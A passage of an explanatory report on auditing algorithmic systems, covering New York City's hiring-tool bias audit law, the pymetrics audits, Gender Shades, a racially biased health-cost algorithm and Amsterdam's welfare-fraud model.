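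In the original hiring example, a quarter of the applicants of each sex were suitable, so this conflict did not arise. The impact ratio of 0.6 correctly indicated a problem that one of the other criteria did not detect, because 87.5% of the recommended applicants in each group were suitable.

But an employer could improve that ratio while making the tool worse. Suppose the employer kept the recommendations for men and chose 80 of the 400 women by lottery. Both selection rates would be 20%, so the impact ratio would be perfect. On average, only 20 of the 80 women would be suitable, so the number of suitable women recommended would fall from 42 to 20.

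Auditors can calculate the impact ratio without deciding which candidates were suitable. This makes it a good first check, as long as someone investigates the causes of any disparities it shows.

### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, toolmakers and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and type of job. Some companies had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

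The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Companies missing from the reports may still have complied with the law, for example because they didn't hire in New York or used software that the law doesn't cover.

Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for a racial or ethnic group or a combination of race and sex. Wright and colleagues had earlier collected 13 different reports and found that 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Some low ratios will therefore be due to chance,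 especially in small groups.

About three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants. The law allows auditors to pool such data from several employers, which can hide what happens at any one of them. Suppose the employer in the example, with its ratio of 0.6, contributes its 1,000 applicants to a pool with 9,000 from other employers, where the tool recommends 20% of both sexes:

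| Data | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer alone | 120 of 600 (20%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 1,080 of 5,400 (20%) | 720 of 3,600 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 1,200 of 6,000 (20%) | 768 of 4,000 (19.2%) | 0.96 |

The employer could publish the 0.96 and comply with the law. Readers often could not tell how much of the data in a real report came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports from different companies that used tools from the same maker, possibly because their data had been pooled.

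Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law permits when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are usually similar for every group, whatever the real tool does, so these audits provide no evidence about its effects. The researchers could not identify the type of data used in the remaining 9% of reports.

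Some reports broke the rules. Reports must give the date when the employer started using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it for 86% of the audits. More than half had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that had stopped using a tool would not have needed one.

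Companies made strong claims despite these problems. One toolmaker wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public summary apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

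Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the counts. The researchers acknowledge that they probably missed some audits.

### Employers that publish nothing

Wright and colleagues studied the law from a job seeker's position by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

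The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer that published no audit might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its recruiters give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It might also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

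This also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.5 may worry that publishing it will lead to a discrimination lawsuit. At the maximum daily fine, a single continuing violation would cost $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a lawsuit could cost much more. Employers with good results have less to lose by publishing. The high ratios in public audits may therefore result more from which employers publish than from how hiring tools perform in general.

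The law relies partly on applicants to avoid employers whose tools look unfair. That is hard for someone who needs a job, because they would have to find the audit, understand the ratios and know of a better employer. The students' experience suggests that even finding the audit is difficult.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had little capacity to deal with these problems. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. Mayuga also said that the agency had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

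Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that enforcement was ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says these concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly.

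The 17 were potential violations, and closer investigation might have ruled some out. But the 32 companies were an unusually easy sample, because the agency took them from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Checking these companies could not uncover employers that had published no audit.

The small number of complaints was not good evidence of compliance either. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if the helpline worked, applicants could hardly complain about a tool they didn't know an employer had used on them.

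The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. Among other things, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer review of audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt wrote their account for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

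The promised improvements deal mainly with employers that someone has reported or that have published an audit. They do much less about null compliance, because addressing it requires the agency to ask employers that have published no audit what software they use and how much weight they give it. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the state auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement.

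The agency has since become more assertive generally. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and that the mayor has expanded the agency's budget and staff. The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

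It is less clear how much of this effort has gone into Local Law 144. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still described the Comptroller's recommendations as steps the agency might take. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, and the state auditors found such actions rare.

### Whether hiring became fairer

No published study appears to show that Local Law 144 has changed who gets interviews or jobs. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination, because employers' discretion hides how many of them use these tools and how the results change over time.

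A rise in published impact ratios would not prove that hiring had become less biased. The ratios could rise because tools improved, because employers with bad results stopped publishing, or because auditors pooled more data. The ratios also describe only the tool's output, and a recruiter can add or remove bias before anyone is hired.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by sending matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and in similar cities without such a law. To attribute any difference to the law, they would need comparable results from before July 2023 and would have to account for other changes in each city's job market. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

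There is some evidence that the law changed employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how those employers chose people instead. If they went back to recruiters who were more biased than the software, applicants were worse off. The law does not require anyone to publish the recruiters' selection rates.

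## Who audits and what they are allowed to see

New York's hiring law requires an independent auditor, but the employer or the toolmaker hires the auditor and supplies most of the data. Even an honest and competent auditor can miss a problem that isn't in the client's data. What an audit can establish therefore depends on who carries it out and what they may examine.

### Four kinds of auditor

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classifies auditors by who engages them. Internal auditors belong to the organisation they examine. External auditors are outsiders hired by the organisation under a contract that typically sets the scope. Third-party auditors, who include regulators, journalists and charities, are not hired by the organisation. Treating regulators separately from the rest of this group is useful because, unlike journalists, they can demand records.

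| Auditor | What they can usually see | Whom they depend on | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Code, records and colleagues | Their employer | Whatever the employer allows |
| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract provides | The client, for this fee and perhaps the next | Whatever the contract allows |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | The government, for powers and budget | Findings, but not trade secrets or personal data |
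| Uninvited researcher | Whatever an ordinary user can see | Funders, but not the auditee | Almost anything, at some legal risk |

Auditors who get more access often depend more on the auditee, because it controls most of what they want to see. Researchers can send fictitious CVs to an employer without asking permission, but they need the employer's consent to see its hiring tool's recommendations on 1,000 real applicants. The employer can demand confidentiality, limit the questions or refuse to cooperate next time.

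The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that nondisclosure agreements almost always covered audit reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, had turned down work because clients insisted on reviewing the audit before its release. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, said lawyers most often rejected her services because a company that finds a problem it can't fix can no longer deny knowing about it.

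Uninvited researchers are not bound by these conditions, but they can examine only the systems they can access. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found racial and gender bias in Amazon's face recognition software without Amazon's involvement. A CV sorter inside an employer's recruitment system is much harder to test from outside. Raji warned that auditors without permission to use a company's software risk breaking computer access laws.

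A regulator with the power to demand records can have both access and independence. It also needs people who can interpret the records, which has been a problem for the agency that enforces New York's hiring law.

### What each level of access can test

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. For the hiring tool, the main possibilities are:

| What the auditor sees | A claim this can test | A question it leaves open |
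|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changing the name on a CV does not change the score | Does the tool treat real applicants fairly? |
| Documents and staff | The provider tested for bias and made someone responsible for the results | Were the tests any good? |
| Training data | The examples of successful staff include enough women | What did the tool learn from them? |
| Model internals | The model does not rely on a known stand-in for sex | How do recruiters use the score? |
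| Live records | The tool recommends men and women at similar rates for each job | If the rates differ, why? |

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) show what an auditor can do with outputs alone. They adapted the matched-application experiments described earlier, making eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, with different names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. They then asked eight language models, all now old, to rate the candidates. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to men and white candidates with the same qualifications.

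A tool can pass this test and still be unfair. Suppose the toolmaker adds a filter that deletes names and pronouns before the model reads a CV. Changing the name would then have no effect, but the model could still mark down applicants for career breaks, which are more common among women. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a pass would therefore give only limited assurance.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add several objections to relying on outputs. A system can receive so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones will reveal a fault, and they may miss rare failures. Auditors also can't tell from outputs whether a behavior comes from the model or from a filter applied to it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

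With access to a model's internals, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail and examine the calculations behind an answer. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether harmful abilities reappear. Access to documents, staff and data helps them decide where to look and trace a fault to the decision that caused it. Companies worry that all this access will expose their secrets. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any test on a model without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room.

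Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least access to a system's outputs, because a bad output is clear evidence about the system itself, whereas a flaw in the training data may or may not affect its behaviour. Access to outputs also lets auditors use the same test on many products and try situations that have not yet arisen. They accept that outputs don't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access, but they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

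The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much access should be standard. Outputs and live records would probably reveal more than the model's internals about whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. Internals seem more useful for finding rare but dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests would not trigger. In either case, every audit report should state what access the auditor had, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

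The auditor must also decide how much evidence is enough. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose an auditor sends the hiring tool CVs from 100 men and 100 equally qualified women, and it recommends 20 of the men and 12 of the women. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair, the tool passes, because luck alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. If the provider has to prove that the true gap is below five percentage points, the tool fails, because the results are compatible with a true gap as large as about 18 points. An auditor who can query the tool freely could send about 330 CVs from each sex, which would be enough to detect a true gap of eight points about four times in five.

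### The audit of pymetrics

The best-documented example of a company opening its hiring software to outside auditors is pymetrics, a US startup that screened applicants with 12 online games based on psychological experiments. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like the client's best employees. It then tested the model on past players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their sex and race. The company promised to release only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule on this test.

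Four researchers at Northeastern University checked this promise in the summer of 2020. They published the results the following year with four pymetrics employees, as Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. (Christo Wilson, who led the audit, is not the Wilson behind the CV experiment described earlier.) A contract fixed the scope in advance, but the auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run. They investigated five questions:

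| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for both sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race as inputs? | No, pymetrics used them only to test the finished models |
| Can a client trick the system into releasing a biased model? | The auditors tried with manipulated employee data and failed |
| Can a careless or dishonest employee release one? | The software did not prevent it, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist's review made it harder |
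| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data distort the test? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but other methods of filling the gaps made little difference |

The auditors read the source code for a blank template and seven completed client projects, one of which came with its full data. They worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided and watched an employee build and release a model. Because pymetrics had selected the material, the auditors had to assume it was representative, although pymetrics had picked five of the projects at random.

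The auditors also took unusual care over money. Pymetrics paid in full, through a grant to the university, before the auditors delivered their findings, so a bad result could not cost them their fee. They could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix them. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* makes public the contract, the budget and an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors. The auditors alone wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, but at the company's request they removed a section on how it trained its models. They could still have had other reasons to please the client, such as the hope of further audits.

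Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit, which had a long list of exclusions. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also did not check the company's later tests of models already in use, or whether the games measured anything relevant to a job.

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, cite the audit as an example of work with a narrow scope, which they say developers often set in advance. They argue that an auditor should also question the assumptions behind a tool, in pymetrics' case that success at work can be predicted from how someone plays a game. Wilson did not claim to have tested this assumption. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), he said he did not feel "entirely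 qualified" to do so because he was not a cognitive scientist. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) is more favourable, treating the audit as a case of a company answering for its commitment to fairness.

Both views are defensible. The auditors answered the questions they set out to answer and were open about what they left out. But a client who hears that pymetrics "passed" may assume that the games identify good workers, even though games with no relation to the job could have passed the same audit.

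### What the records of real applicants showed

Another team later obtained the live records that the 2020 audit had not examined. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. With all applications pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. This agreed with the company's own finding that its tools met the four-fifths rule.

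The result changed when the researchers examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) had an impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap too large to attribute to chance. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers found the same problem for Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

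The records also let the researchers follow the same person across employers. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% (only about 20 people) were not recommended for any, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were unrelated. No single employer's audit could have identified these people.

These results do not contradict the 2020 audit. Its auditors confirmed that pymetrics tested each model on a reference group before release, but warned that this group might not resemble the people who later applied. The new study also has limits, because most applicants did not state their race and the researchers could not tell who would have done the job well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, reports that pymetrics' current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

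The researchers had good access and considerable independence. Pymetrics could review the paper for 30 days and ask them to remove confidential information, but could not veto the findings. But the company had shared the data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing theirs. They therefore recommend that lawmakers consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

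### Audit washing

Audit washing means using an audit to appear more accountable than one is. A company can do this by commissioning a sham audit or by citing a narrow audit to support a broad claim.

Critics accused HireVue, which sells video interviews and other hiring assessments, of the second. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by the auditor ORCAA, covers only the company's ready-made assessments for early-career and campus recruits. In January 2021, a HireVue press release quoted ORCAA's finding that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to The Markup, ORCAA had interviewed people affected by the software, including job candidates, but had not examined its code or training data.

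HireVue replied that it had published the report and stated its limited scope in the press release, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. If so, the company did not hide anything, but many readers will remember only the endorsement.

Several remedies have been proposed, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

- Set criteria would stop a company from choosing a test it already passes. They need to be good criteria, though, and New York's rules allow auditors to pool data in a way that can hide an employer's own results.
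- Accreditation would exclude people who call themselves auditors without the necessary skills. It would not stop a skilled auditor from trying to please a client.
- Liability for false assurance would give auditors a reason to be careful. Courts would need agreed standards to decide what a careful auditor should have found, and without them auditors might simply promise less.
- Access rights would let researchers work without the auditee's goodwill. Bommasani and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes platforms with at least 45 million EU users share data with researchers, as a model for hiring.
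- If a government body chose the auditor, the auditee could not shop around for a lenient one. The body would need enough expertise to choose well, and someone would still have to pay.

The last of these addresses the conflict of interest most directly. A weaker version limits how long a company can keep the same auditor. Cen and Alur note that the Digital Services Act does this, but its limit is ten consecutive years, which is long enough for an auditor to form a close relationship with a client.

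### Borrowing from financial auditing

Many of these remedies come from financial auditing, where an outside accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow accepted rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI. An accredited auditor with safeguards against conflicts of interest would assess whether a system meets public criteria and publish at least part of the result.

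Lam and colleagues prefer auditors to verify the auditee's own tests instead of running new ones. The employer or toolmaker would calculate the selection rates, and the auditor would check the data, the method and the qualifications of whoever did the work. This is cheaper when a company already has internal auditors, and outside auditors do not have to judge their own tests. Lam and colleagues concede that it also makes rubber-stamping easier. All of them are affiliated with BABL AI, a company that sells such audits.

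BABL AI audited pymetrics this way. In its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), the lead auditor gives an opinion on pymetrics's claims about its bias testing, and pymetrics is responsible for the accuracy of the documents. The report acknowledges that no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms existed.

The main weakness of comparing AI audits to financial audits is that AI auditors have no shared rule for choosing between two definitions of fairness, and no outside party who can confirm which applicants were suitable. Accountants disagree about difficult cases, but they share detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, and can often confirm a figure with a bank.

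Financial accounts also describe a period that has ended, whereas a provider can change a model the day after the audit, so Wilson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the software they saw in the summer of 2020. Unlike investors, who can sell their shares if they distrust a company's accounts, applicants who distrust a hiring tool may still need the job.

Companies normally pay the firms that audit their finances, so financial auditing hasn't solved the problem of payment either. Countries have responded by setting up bodies to oversee auditors, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. AI auditing would probably need something similar, though Lam and colleagues cite the worry that this only moves the question of whom to trust from the company to its auditor, and then to whoever checks the auditor.

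### Outside audits of frontier developers

Governments and researchers are now applying these ideas to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the known outside audits of such models were voluntary and relied mainly on the models' outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could then see how thorough an audit was, as well as whether the developer passed.

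Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law is similar to California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, so auditors will probably focus on whether a developer follows its own framework. If so, the developer will write much of the standard it is audited against, as AstraZeneca did.

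On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are to be hired.

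Audits of this kind mainly concern the principle of avoiding harm, especially severe harm from misuse, loss of control or model theft. They also serve accountability, because somebody outside the company checks whether it keeps its promises. They have much less to do with fairness or a person's ability to contest a decision. An auditor could correctly find that a developer guards its model well and tests it for dangerous abilities, while a hiring tool built on that model recommends 70% of suitable men and 42% of suitable women. To find that gap, someone would need the employer's records, which the developer's auditor has no obvious reason to request and the developer may not have.

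## Whether audits change the systems they examine

Even an auditor with full access and no ties to the auditee can only report what is wrong. Suppose an auditor finds that the hiring tool recommends 70% of suitable men but only 42% of suitable women. Women will benefit only if someone who controls the tool learns of the gap, can fix it and has a reason to spend money on the fix. The fix must then keep working on new applicants.

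If the provider adjusts the tool until it does well on the auditor's 1,000 CVs, it has corrected only a metric, not the system, unless the tool also recommends suitable men and women equally often on CVs that nobody used in the audit. Even then, recruiters could still pass over the women it recommends, so the audit has prevented harm only if women get interviews they would otherwise have missed.

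### Face analysis and the effect of being named

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. In April and May 2017, they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii, on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the products classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, but they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

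The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two did so after about six months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
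|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies' response to the audit looks like good evidence that public pressure works. Their systems improved most for the group the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse beside rivals that had improved.

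But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is not a controlled experiment, because nobody chose at random which companies to name. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so it had felt some of the pressure too. More importantly, nobody had tested either company in 2017. If Kairos had misclassified 40% of darker-skinned women then, it would have improved about as much as IBM without being named. The named companies may also have started work on better versions before they saw the results, especially IBM, which needed only 66 days.

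Later events at Amazon support the pressure explanation. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon also released an updated version after an audit named it. However, both Amazon and Microsoft then had smaller gaps between groups in guessing gender, which auditors had tested publicly, than in the study's other tasks. Companies may therefore fix only what they expect auditors to check.

This limits how much the improvement helps people. Police searching for a suspect need software that correctly matches one face to another, and accuracy at guessing gender doesn't ensure that. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from across the industry. When comparing two photographs, the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones, depending on the algorithm.

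A company can also improve a metric by changing how it counts, as IBM did. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. A customer who needed an answer for every photograph would have seen far more errors.

Microsoft and Face++ seem to have improved their software and not only its test scores, because the researchers had not given any company the test photographs. But the published paper contained enough information to rebuild the test, so the companies could have tuned their software to it.

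Nobody measured how many people avoided a wrong result because of the new versions. The audits may have prevented more harm by giving campaigners evidence than by improving the software. Civil rights groups and politicians cited *Gender Shades* in letters about police use of face recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until federal law regulated the technology. These decisions followed widespread protests for racial equity, so the audits were at most one cause. The technical fix also had a drawback, because to make its training data more varied, IBM collected photographs from the website Flickr without giving the people who had uploaded them a chance to refuse.

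### A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

It is harder to get a company to change a product that works as intended than one that makes obvious mistakes, as the face-analysis products did. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

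The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Because of this gap, accurate predictions of cost underestimated how sick Black patients were. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have passed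 the algorithm.

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. The share of Black patients among those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Human review did little to raise the share of Black patients enrolled. Doctors saw information about every patient who scored above the 55th percentile and could consider enrolling them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

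The proposed correction was to predict something else. The researchers trained three new versions on the same kind of data and compared the top 3% of patients under each:

| What the version predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
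| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness rather than cost identifies more of the sick patients but fewer of those whose care is expensive. Whether this is an improvement depends on the programme's goals, which include saving money.

The team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

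This metric is unusually good because it measures illness directly, but the result still comes from a test on stored data. When the study appeared, the researchers only hoped to include the improvement in a future version. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the product as Optum's Impact Pro and reported that Optum was working with the researchers on the problem. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* also described a collaboration in progress.

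Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, was more defensive. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, it said that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, but Obermeyer and colleagues had objected to the choice to predict cost. UnitedHealth added that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care that doctors could address.

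None of these accounts establishes which version hospitals later used. Patients would have benefited only if Optum released a corrected score, hospitals adopted it, and the programme improved the health of the people it newly enrolled. Places are also limited, so some healthier patients would have lost theirs. The 84% is evidence that the bias could be fixed, but not that anyone received better care.

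### Amsterdam's test of its own welfare model

In Amsterdam, the organisation that found a problem with an AI system could also stop it. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of the applications they investigated showed no wrongdoing. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It also had a strong political reason to avoid discrimination after the childcare benefits affair.

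Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could still learn the investigators' biases. It also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
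|---|---|---|
| Share of the group whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. This choice was reasonable, and the city could explain it.

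The first bias test used real applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff re-investigated those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

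The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means counting some past cases more than others. In an invented example, the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom made serious errors, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The city could count each Western applicant with errors as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, and swap the two weights for applicants without errors. Each group would then have 50 cases with errors and 50 without, so characteristics that merely indicate nationality would not help the model predict errors.

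In tests, this almost removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap on the measure in the third row of the table. It also made the model worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city missed this because it had not compared parents with other applicants.

The city also sought outside advice. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to leave out age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

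Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, also objected that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not rule out discrimination against migrant women, and that this discrimination would be hard to detect.

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people for investigation than planned and was no better than caseworkers at choosing the right ones. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

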